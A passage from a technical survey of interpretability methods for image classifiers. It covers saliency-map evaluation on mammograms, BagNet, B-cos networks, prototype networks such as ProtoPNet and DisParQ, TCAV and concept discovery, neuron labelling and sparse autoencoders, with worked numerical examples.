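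The gradient map of an altered picture still correctly shows how small changes to each pixel would affect the classifier's score, so scrambling the classifier's weights would not expose the attack. But the map is useless as an explanation of the label. Anyone who relies on maps as evidence, such as an auditor, therefore needs to know where the pictures came from and whether a little added noise changes the maps substantially.

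### Finding the tumour is a different test

Medical researchers often test a saliency map by comparing it with an outline that a doctor has drawn around the disease. Older benchmarks, including one by Arun and colleagues from 2021, did this for chest X-rays, and the practice has spread to other scans. The overlap shows whether the map marks the disease. It doesn't show whether the map describes the classifier, because the classifier may have used something other than the disease.

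Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested saliency maps on mammograms. Dense breast tissue and many tumours both look white on these images, so the tissue can hide tumours. Jaheen trained three kinds of network to tell malignant from benign lesions, and compared their maps with radiologists' outlines on 1,345 images of cancers from 751 patients. Each image was given to networks trained without that patient's images. In one test, a map scored a hit if its highest point lay within 5 millimetres of the lesion. Grad-CAM hit 58% of the cancers in non-dense breasts and 44% in dense ones.

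A hit rate is hard to interpret without its chance level, because a random point hits a large lesion in a small breast fairly often. Here, chance alone would have made the hit rate about one percentage point higher in dense breasts, so it did not cause the gap. Jaheen's other measure accounts for chance. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of average saliency per pixel inside the lesion to that in the rest of the breast. A lesion that covers 1% of the breast and gets 2% of the saliency scores about 1 bit, and a uniform map scores 0. The Grad-CAM maps scored 0.86 bits lower in dense breasts, which means the ratio was 45% lower.

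Jaheen then looked for the origin of the gap with several controls:

- Networks with random weights showed no gap, so it came from something the trained networks had learned.
- A simple filter that marks small bright spots, without any network, did 0.44 bits worse in dense breasts. The lesions there are harder to see, but this accounts for only part of the gap.
- Lesions in dense breasts were more often calcifications, clusters of tiny specks, which all the methods located less well than solid lumps. Adjusting for this and other differences between the cases reduced the Grad-CAM gap to 0.15 bits, too small to distinguish from zero.

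Jaheen points out that the last adjustment may remove too much. If dense tissue hides lumps and leaves mainly calcifications for radiologists to find, then lesion type is part of the effect of density.

To test faithfulness, Jaheen used ROAD, removing up to 20% of the breast. In 94% to 99% of the images, removing the most salient pixels first lowered the malignancy score more than removing the least salient first. This test is easy to pass, and the maps passed it even on many images where their highest point missed the cancer. Jaheen also filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue, did the same to regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast, and compared the drops in the score. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, so some of the maps that missed a tumour there probably described the classifier correctly, because it relied on something else.

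A saliency map can also match doctors' outlines without describing the classifier, and this error is harder to notice. Jaheen cites a study in which a fixed map of where lesions usually occur located them better than maps from trained classifiers did. The fixed map would score well against doctors' outlines even though it is the same for every patient and every network.

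## Classifiers that show their evidence as patches and prototypes

Some classifiers compute each class score by summing the values in a heatmap, so they need no separate saliency method. Others compare parts of the image with stored parts of training images and add up the similarity scores. Both kinds are interpretable by design, at least in their last steps. How much a person learns from them depends on what the summed numbers mean and how the network computes them.

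### Adding up evidence from small patches

BagNet is a convolutional network in which no activation depends on more than a small square of the picture. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built it from ResNet-50 by replacing many of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which do not mix neighbouring positions. BagNet computes 2,048 activations for each patch, which can be, for example, 33 by 33 pixels. A weighted sum of these activations gives the patch's evidence for each class, and the class score is the average over all patches. If four patches have evidence of 9, 3, 0 and −4 for "tench", a large fish, the tench score is 8 / 4 = 2. The heatmap displays the exact four numbers that were averaged.

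BagNet also removes the ambiguity between products and sums that integrated gradients leave, because it cannot multiply the evidence from two distant patches. If two changes to a picture are more than a patch apart, their effects on the class score add up. For example, the effect of covering both the head and the tail of the fish is the sum of the effects of covering each one separately.

BagNet ignores how the parts are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would therefore count as stronger evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. Ignoring arrangement lowers accuracy less than one might expect. With patches of 33 pixels, the correct label was among BagNet's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, an ordinary network. With patches of 17 pixels, it was among the top five for 80.5%, about the level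 of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. BagNet processes about 155 pictures per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

The maps exposed several shortcuts. The patches with the most evidence for "tench" often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Text was the main evidence for "book jacket", so BagNet confused book jackets with printed T-shirts. But the maps don't explain how 2,048 activations turned a picture of fingers into evidence. A viewer has to guess whether the skin colour, the shape or the green background mattered. Brendel and Bethge therefore use "interpretability" only for how the network combines evidence from patches.

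### One linear map per picture

B-cos networks can use the whole picture and still produce contributions that add up. Böhle (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, introduced them, and Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, extended them to more kinds of network. A B-cos neuron scales its weights w to length 1, then multiplies the usual weighted sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input x:

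output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

Take B = 2 and the input (3, 4), which has length 5. The weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, the highest possible. The weights (1, 0) give a sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. To get high scores for the right class, training has to align the weights with patterns that occur in that class. Böhle and colleagues draw the resulting weights in colour, and the drawings look like parts of the object.

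For any one input, the cosine is just a number. The neuron with weights (1, 0) therefore acts like a plain weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0), since 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8. A series of weighted sums collapses into a single one, so the whole network equals

S(x) = W(x) × x

where the matrix W(x) depends on the picture. Multiplying each pixel value by its entry in the row for "cat" gives that pixel's contribution to the cat score, and the contributions add up to the score exactly. To achieve this, Böhle and colleagues removed the constants that networks normally add in each layer. They also store every colour value r together with 1 − r, because a black pixel would otherwise be zero and could never contribute.

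On CIFAR-10, a B-cos network with B = 2 reached 93.2% accuracy, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-56 (93.0%). Raising B to 2.5 reduced accuracy to 92.4% but made the maps more focused. On ImageNet, the strongest B-cos models exceed 80%. To test the maps, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine pictures of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class fell in that class's cell. The built-in maps beat the post-hoc methods on every architecture they tried. In vision transformers, the pixel contributions do not quite add up to the class score, because part of the score comes from the signals that encode each patch's position.

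A B-cos map correctly breaks down the score of the picture at hand, but it doesn't predict how the score would change if part of the picture were different, because W(x) would change too. In the example above, the second input contributes exactly 0 to the output of 1.8. Yet if it falls from 4 to 0, the input becomes (3, 0), the cosine rises to 1 and the output rises to 3. BagNet's map does predict the effect of such changes, for patches that are far enough apart.

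### Exact sums over learned patterns

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) places a sparse autoencoder inside a B-cos network to show what the network has found as well as where. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. FaCT's dictionaries have 8,192 or 16,384 items, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 are active at each position. The later layers receive only the rewritten activations, so each class score is an exact sum of the items' contributions. Each item's activation is also an exact sum of pixel contributions. In one photograph of a school bus, an item that responds to yellow contributes 4.3% of the class score.

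This helps explain errors that a saliency map can only locate. FaCT labelled one basketball photograph "volleyball". Items for balls, jerseys and bare limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores, and other items contributed to only one, so the researchers could see which evidence the two sports share.

The rewriting loses some information, and accuracy on ImageNet falls up to 3 percentage points below the original B-cos network's. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also deleted items one at a time, starting with the largest contribution. The class score fell faster than when they ranked items by earlier importance measures. In one middle layer, deleting only a few items ruined the accuracy, because a small group of items contributes to every decision. These items may be essential to the computation, but they don't help much to explain why the network classifies a particular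 picture as a bus.

In a study with 38 volunteers, people rated FaCT's items as far more interpretable than ordinary B-cos channels. Highlighting the contributing pixels raised ratings most for items from early layers, by about half a point on a five-point scale. These ratings show that people see a meaning in the items, but not that the meaning is correct. An automatic naming method labelled the limb item in the basketball example "flexible", and a bad name like this can't be detected from the sums, which are exact whatever an item is called.

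### How ProtoPNet scores a bird

A prototype network attaches an example to each piece of evidence instead of a name. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, which classifies a picture in five steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a vector of between 128 and 512 numbers. These are the patch vectors.
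2. The network computes the squared distance d² between every patch vector and every prototype, which is a stored vector of the same length.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + e)), where e is a small constant.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity anywhere in the grid.
5. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get the class scores.

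ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for the 200 species in the CUB bird photographs. It compares every prototype with each of a picture's 49 patch vectors, so it computes 98,000 distances for each prediction.

With e set to 0.0001, if the nearest patch vector has a squared distance of 0.02 from a prototype, the similarity is log(1.02 / 0.0201), or about 3.93. At a squared distance of 0.3 it is about 1.47, and for an exact copy it is 9.21. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a stored head of its own species and 1.447 to a stored head of a Brewer's sparrow. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. With those weights, the two matches would add 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 to the score for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 to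 the score for the Brewer's sparrow.

Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The loss penalises wrong labels, pictures with no patch close to a prototype of their own class, and pictures with a patch close to a prototype of a different class. The program then projects each prototype, replacing it with the nearest patch vector from a training picture of the same class, so that the prototype can be shown as a piece of a real picture. Chen and colleagues prove that projection cannot change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class is far enough ahead. Finally, the program adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning like "it isn't a Brewer's sparrow, so it must be something else".

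The accuracy on birds depended on the convolutional layers underneath:

| Convolutional layers | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

For these tests, the researchers cropped every photograph to the bird, using boxes that come with the collection. On uncropped photographs, three ProtoPNets reached accuracies of only 72.7% to 75.7%. Adding up the scores of three networks raised accuracy to 84.8% on cropped photographs, but reading the complete model then means looking through 6,000 prototypes.

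### Decision trees and scoring sheets

ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, which makes it the closest of these models to the rearrest list. At each node, the network checks whether any patch resembles the node's prototype, and the answer determines the next node. A tree with nine checks on every path has 511 of these nodes, but each prediction uses only nine. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that ProtoTree needs only about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet. In the paper's experiments, ProtoTree reached 82.1% accuracy on bird images, against 75.9% for ProtoPNet, though the two used different convolutional layers.

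The path is short, but its conditions are harder to read than "two or three prior offences". Because ProtoTree's prototypes do not belong to any class, the early checks on the path to "western grebe" compared the bird with patches that had little to do with grebes. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found one of these prototypes barely understandable. A tree like this has the form of a rule list, but its conditions lack the shared meaning that makes a rule list useful.

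PIP-Net gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1. Each class adds up the scores of a few relevant prototypes, multiplied by weights that are never negative. If a striped wing scores 0.9 with a weight of 2 and a pointed beak scores 0.8 with a weight of 1, the class gets 2.6 points. Evidence can count only in favour of a class, which keeps the scoring simple. An extra training stage without labels encourages each prototype to respond to the same part in different pictures. However, PIP-Net skips projection, so its prototypes may not correspond to any actual training patch. Users see the patches that activate a prototype most and have to infer what it stands for.

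### Matches that people do not see

ProtoPNet's class score is a weighted sum of similarities, but "similar" here means that two vectors are close. Brendel and Bethge warned early on that pictures with similar vectors need not share anything a person would recognise. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this for ProtoPNet in 2021, when they found that deliberately altered pixels, and even JPEG compression artefacts, could produce matches that make no sense to a viewer.

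The box that ProtoPNet draws to show a match can also mark the wrong place, even though the sum that follows is exact. Like Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet enlarges a coarse grid. It then draws the box around the brightest area. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels in the enlarged map, but its vector depends on a much larger part of the photograph. BagNet avoids this mismatch by using small patches.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues give examples of the resulting confusion. A prototype from a rusty blackbird showed the neck, but its best matches in test pictures included the eyes, the beak and the neck. They also tried a form of relevance propagation that traces each match back to pixels. For a red-breasted merganser, it highlighted the beak, while ProtoPNet's box showed the back of the head. A user who saw both results would have no easy way to choose between them.

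Several scores measure such faults using the body parts marked in the CUB photographs. A prototype is consistent if it falls on the same part in different pictures, and stable if it stays there when the picture changes slightly. Purity, a related score, also measures how well a prototype keeps to one part. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists a test purity of 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.14 for ProtoTree and 0.93 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net's score depends heavily on its finer grid of 28 by 28 cells and on retraining the whole network. With a 7 by 7 grid and most of the network frozen, it fell to 0.34.

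These scores work only if the parts that matter have labels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found items in their own model for ship masts and for the white blaze on a dog's face, which the part labels did not cover. They compare the highlighted regions using vectors from a second neural network, DINOv2. This comparison needs no part labels, but it measures only whether DINOv2 gives the regions similar vectors.

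Many prototypes are also redundant. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, show a class for which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes covered nearly identical wing patterns. A reader could mistake these for six separate reasons for the classification, when they are closer to one. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten prototypes were on the background. Lin and Wright's network links each prototype to a separate attention head and uses outlines of the birds to penalise matches on the background. It raised accuracy from 76.13% to 81.69% and the diversity score from 0.152 to 0.427, out of a maximum of 1.

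In medicine, researchers often use prototypes without testing whether the explanations are faithful. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 papers on medical images in detail. Only 26 offered explanations based on parts or cases, and only four tested whether the explanations were faithful.

### How many matches settle a prediction

ProtoPNet's explanations usually show only the few strongest matches, but many weaker ones also contribute to the score. Two images could therefore share their strongest matches and still get different labels. An abductive latent explanation is a set of matches that is enough to guarantee the label. It applies the idea of a sufficient pixel set to prototypes. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many kinds of prototype network.

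The simplest version lists matches from the strongest down. An unlisted match can be no stronger than the last one listed, and in ProtoPNet it can't be below 0. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with three prototypes each. Each prototype counts only towards its own class, with a weight of 1. The similarities are 6, 3 and 1 for A and 2, 1 and 0.5 for B.

| Matches listed | Lowest possible score for A | Highest possible score for B | Guaranteed? |
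|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 18 | No |
| 6, 3 | 9 | 9 | No |
| 6, 3, 2 | 9 | 6 | Yes |

Although A's full score of 10 is far above B's 3.5, it takes three of the six matches to settle the prediction. The number needed grows quickly with the size of the model. If B had ten prototypes instead of three, it could score as high as 20 given the same three matches. With ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes, the handful of matches shown for a typical picture may be far too few to guarantee the prediction. The number needed also varies between pictures, so no fixed number is safe for every picture.

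Distances between the prototypes can shorten the list. If a patch vector is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the second. Its similarity to the second prototype is then between about 0.03 and 0.06, so the list can omit that prototype. Soria and colleagues derive similar bounds for networks that compare angles instead of distances. These bounds use ordinary geometry and avoid the slow solvers that proofs about pixels require.

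The guarantee covers every picture with the listed matches, not just tiny variations of one photograph. But the matches depend on the network's own measure of similarity, which can differ from a person's. If the network matches a stored prototype of a neck to what a person sees as a beak, the explanation will be confusing even though the label is guaranteed.

### Newer systems and the faults they reduce

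ProtoQuant, by Janusz and colleagues, mainly addresses instability. It leaves an existing network unchanged, learns a fixed collection of typical patch vectors from it, and trains a scoring sheet like PIP-Net's on top. In a test that makes small changes to bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, while that of ProtoQuant with a vision transformer fell from 85.21% to 84.86%. The strength of ProtoQuant's matches also hardly changed. However, their locations moved almost as much as ProtoPNet's, scoring 20.3 against ProtoPNet's 24.0, where lower is better. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to the way such systems draw the highlighted regions, which is the enlarged-grid problem again.

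*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reduces redundancy and simplifies training. It reserves five channels for each class and makes all the channels compete at every position, so that one position cannot strongly support two of them. Each channel then takes its value from a single position. Carretero and colleagues report the second-best consistency and stability among prototype networks on the birds. They call the selected patch "the exact evidence" for the channel, but this overstates the result, because OPAL finds the patch by simply rescaling a cell of a coarse grid to the photograph, and the cell's value may depend on pixels outside the patch.

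*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a vocabulary of parts. It starts from DINOv2, a model trained on unlabeled pictures, and describes each picture with at most 16 of 1,024 learned parts. Every position in the picture belongs to exactly one part, so the regions cannot overlap. A separate code records how each part looks in that picture, such as the type of wheel.

Pardyl and colleagues tested DisParQ's parts on 120 people, using birds, cars and a collection of objects with labelled parts. Participants rated how consistently each prototype captured the same part, then picked which of four marked regions in a new picture belonged to the prototype. They picked correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, a model that names its concepts in words, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The picking task is better evidence of shared meaning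 than the ratings because it has a right answer, but people still misidentified DisParQ's parts nearly a third of the time. The task also didn't test whether people could tell a correct prediction from a wrong one, which the HIVE study examined for earlier prototype networks.

DisParQ also replaces the simple sum, using a small transformer to combine the parts and their codes before a linear classifier produces the label. It measures a part's importance by removing the part and running the transformer again, which is a deletion test on parts instead of pixels. The four most important parts account for 56% to 100% of the total drop in the class score. Removing the appearance codes lowers accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, so a person who reads only the list of parts misses some of what the prediction depends on.

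### Does readable evidence cost accuracy?

Rudin's claim that readable models need not lose accuracy applies to ProtoPNet, which she helped to develop, and to its successors. The fairest test compares each system with the ordinary network it builds on:

| System | Pictures | Network underneath | Ordinary accuracy | Interpretable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% |
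| ProtoQuant | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% |
| ProtoQuant | ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% |
| OPAL | Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| DisParQ | Birds | DINOv2 | 90.4% | 89.4% |
| DisParQ | ImageNet | DINOv2 | 83.4% | 83.2% |

Most of the losses are about one percentage point or less, and the largest is three. OPAL's apparent gain in accuracy is measured against a weak baseline. Janusz and colleagues got 88.4% from the same ordinary network on the same birds, more than OPAL's 85.6%. Carretero and colleagues also found that larger versions of the ordinary network did worse than the small one, which suggests that the way they trained the network did not suit it.

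Rudin's claim is therefore nearly right about accuracy, but these models are interpretable in a narrower sense than a rule list, because every system in the table still relies on a large, unreadable network to turn pixels into vectors. Accuracy also depends on how much evidence the model may use. ProtoQuant labelled 87.76% of the birds correctly with its whole collection of prototypes. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most important prototypes for each species, which made the scoring sheet short enough to read, accuracy fell to 67.21%. Retraining the model to work with the shorter sheet raised accuracy to 86.07%, 1.7 percentage points below the original.

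## Finding human concepts inside a trained classifier

Prototype networks show parts of images as evidence, and people have to work out what those parts have in common. Post-hoc concept methods instead look for named concepts, such as "striped" or "red wing", in the activations of a classifier trained only to predict class labels. However, the activations that a method labels "striped" may correspond to some other property, and even if the label is right, the classifier may not use stripes in its prediction.

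### Do stripes count towards "zebra"?

Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". A user defines a concept by collecting example pictures, and the network needs no retraining. To find out whether stripes matter to the prediction "zebra", the user takes these steps:

1. Collect some striped pictures and some random pictures.
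2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activation vectors. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept vector v.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute how steeply the zebra score rises along v.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it rises.

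Let h(x) be the layer's activations for picture x, and let g be the rest of the network, which turns them into the zebra score. Then

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

Suppose the layer has only two activations, which average (4, 3) for striped pictures and (1, 2) for random ones. The simplest version of the method subtracts the random average from the striped one instead of using a linear classifier, so v = (3, 1).

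| Zebra photograph | Slope of the zebra score for each activation | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 |

The class score rises for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if every slope were a thousand times smaller, because the method uses only the sign of each slope. If the chosen layer feeds straight into the final weighted sum, every photograph has the same slope, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

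A linear classifier can usually find some boundary between two small groups of vectors, even if both groups come from random pictures. TCAV therefore repeats the procedure with several random sets and compares the scores with those of random directions, which average about 0.5. Suppose five runs with striped pictures give 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and five runs with random pictures instead give 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The difference between the averages is 0.3, or 3.8 times its standard error, so stripes pass the test at the usual 5% level, which requires about 2.3 times. But "high contrast" or "black and white" might pass too, because the test compares stripes only with random directions, not with similar concepts.

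### How much depends on the examples and the layer

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next just by drawing different random pictures. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, so using ten times as many pictures reduces the typical error by a factor of about three. The TCAV score may still fluctuate, because if the slope along v is zero for some photographs, a tiny change in v can make it positive or negative, which moves those photographs in or out of the count. Averaging the score over several separate runs helps, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

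Random pictures take almost no effort to collect, but somebody has to choose the concept pictures. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used labelled collection, has about 50 pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy's group in which two collections of examples for the same concept gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions, a problem that adding more random pictures doesn't fix.

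The choice of layer also matters. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes how concept vectors can be inconsistent across layers, meaning that no vector in one layer reproduces the effect of adding a given vector in another. Vectors can also be entangled with those of related concepts or depend on where in the picture the concept appears. A TCAV score for stripes therefore applies only to one layer and one set of striped pictures, so a careful user will try several of each.

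### Concepts that nobody asked about

TCAV tests only the concepts that a user thinks of. ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for candidate concepts automatically. It cuts the images of a class into segments, computes each segment's activations and clusters segments with similar activations. For vans, one cluster might contain mostly wheels and another mostly road surface. ACE then computes a TCAV score for each cluster.

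A cluster algorithm has to put each segment into one group, even if it shows two things. CRAFT, from Fel and colleagues in 2023, avoids this with non-negative matrix factorisation:

A ≈ U × W

Each row of A holds the activations of one piece of a picture. The rows of W are the discovered concepts, and U records how much of each concept a piece contains. These amounts are never negative. For example, three pieces with activations (2, 0, 1), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 1) need only two concepts, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0). The first piece contains the first concept, the second piece contains the second, and the third piece contains both. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT can split it by factorising the activations of an earlier layer.

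Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, point out that clustering is a kind of matrix factorisation with stricter limits on U. They also note that people still have to name whatever these methods find, and that some of it may have no name.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from words instead. A language model lists visible attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A segmentation program then looks for each attribute in the pictures, and ConEx keeps those it finds often enough, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. The concept vector is the average activation of up to 100 segments that show the attribute, minus the average for segments that show other attributes. Because the vectors come from segments rather than whole photographs, they should contain less of the background.

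Elisha and colleagues showed 58 people pictures with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of examples the concept belonged to. People chose correctly 72% of the time for ConEx, 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD, another discovery method, compared with 20% by guessing. This is good evidence that people can recognise ConEx's concepts, but not that the classifier relies on them.

### A concept can be present without being used

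Suppose a layer has two activations, and the network computes its zebra score by multiplying the first by five. The second is high exactly when the picture contains stripes, so we can detect stripes from this layer with perfect accuracy. But changing the second activation has no effect on the zebra score, so the network represents stripes without using that representation to score zebras.

TCAV is meant to detect the difference, since the slope along (0, 1) is zero. But if the striped examples also have high contrast, which raises the first activation a little, the concept vector might be (1, 3) instead. The slope along this vector is 5 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 5 for every zebra photograph, so the TCAV score for stripes is 1, even though the network's output depends on contrast and not on stripes.

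Elisha and colleagues measure a concept's presence and use separately. For presence, they compute the cosine similarity between the concept vector and the activations of new segments that show the concept. For use, they compute the concept vector's cosine similarity with the slope of the class score. On ResNet-50, ConEx averages 0.68 for presence and about 0.28 for use, compared with 0.53 and 0.23 for ACE. The presence comparison is somewhat biased towards ConEx because the new segments come from its own procedure. The use measure still depends on a slope, so the contrast problem can affect it too.

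An intervention gives stronger evidence. ConEx blanks out the region where it finds a concept and measures the relative drop in the class probability p:

[p(picture) − p(picture without the region)] / p(picture)

If the probability of "hornbill" falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when a researcher removes the beak from the image, the relative drop is 0.75. Like any deletion test, this can show that the region mattered, but not that its yellow colour did. To test the colour alone, the researcher has to change it without altering the rest of the beak, or change the matching activation inside the network.

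### Names for single neurons

Another approach takes a neuron and asks what it detects. Here "neuron" means one channel of a convolutional layer. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the Broden pictures, in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, describe its rule. The program marks the pixels where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%, then computes

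overlap = (pixels in both the neuron's area and the concept's area) / (pixels in either)

If the overlap is greater than 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector of that concept, which is a low threshold. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 1,000 pixels, people have marked 5,000 pixels as "dog", and 300 pixels are in both groups. The overlap is 300 / 5,700, or about 0.053, so the neuron counts as a dog detector even though 70% of the pixels it is strongly active on are not marked "dog".

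CLIP-Dissect finds a word to describe a neuron without needing pictures with marked pixels. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to score how well each word in a list fits each picture in a large set. It also records the neuron's activation on each picture, then chooses the word whose scores best follow those activations. The best version of this comparison rewards words that fit the pictures that activate the neuron most and penalises words that fit nearly every picture. With a list of 20,000 common English words, CLIP-Dissect can name the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes.

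Each neuron in the last layer stands for a class, so its correct label is known. In a network for recognising places, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name for 58% of the neurons that both methods could have named correctly, and Network Dissection for 44%. Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 chosen at random and found CLIP-Dissect's description a good match for 65.5%.

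Some neurons don't correspond to a single human concept. In InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so some neurons have to represent several.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the shared properties. FaCT builds one into the classifier, but most researchers train one afterwards on the activations of a finished network. The network's activation vector x, for one patch or for a whole picture, goes in, and the autoencoder computes

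z = σ(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The matrix W_enc gives every item in the dictionary a score. The function σ then sets many of the scores to zero, for example all the negative ones, or all but the K largest. The dictionary itself is W_dec. Each of its columns is one item, a direction with as many numbers as x, and x̂ is the sum of these directions in the amounts given by z. Training adjusts the matrices and the constant b to minimise

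‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the amounts in z)

so that the copy is accurate and the total amount stays small. (Versions that keep only the K largest scores drop the second term.)

For example, suppose b is zero and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and these coefficients add up to 7. It is also 5 times the third direction, and training favours this description because 5 is less than 7. If (0.6, 0.8) happens to be the direction for "striped", the autoencoder has found it even though neither of the two original activations stands for stripes.

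The items in the dictionary don't come with names. A person or a language model usually names an item by looking at the pictures that activate it most, but those pictures share many properties. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) describe an item that was active for birds with pale tail feathers. The tail's position or the birds being in flight could also have explained the activation. They multiplied the item's activation, added the resulting change to the patch vectors, and turned the vectors back into a picture with a separate decoder. Raising the activation made the tail whiter.

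To test how much each kind of evidence tells an observer, they showed a language model the evidence for an item and two new pictures, and asked which picture activated the item more. There were 1,000 items for each collection, and the researchers chose pairs of pictures that looked alike but differed strongly in the item's activation. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for DINOv3, an image model:

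| Evidence for the item | North American birds | CUB birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Most activating pictures | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Most and least activating pictures | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same plus altered pictures | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The altered pictures help a little on birds and cars. In the first row, the language model used verbal descriptions of items for bird photographs and did only 9 to 13 percentage points better than a coin toss, although it had written the descriptions itself. The least activating pictures add the most, probably because they rule out properties that don't affect the item's activation. The alterations are also unreliable. When Gu and colleagues turned a patch item up or down, its measured activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4%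 of the time.

### Comparing items with what people have labelled

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use labels that people had already given to the pictures, such as the 312 attributes in CUB. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 items, on vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute, a program picks up to three items and predicts that the attribute is there if any of them is active. It scores the prediction with

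F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose ten birds have spotted breasts. One item is active for six of them and for no other bird, so it scores 12 / 16, or 0.75. A second item is active for the other four and for one bird without spots. Together the two items score 20 / 21, or 0.95. Large dictionaries match more attributes by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

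Even so, all the autoencoders scored well below linear classifiers trained on the attributes directly. The vectors contain the information, but the autoencoders recover only some of it as separate items.

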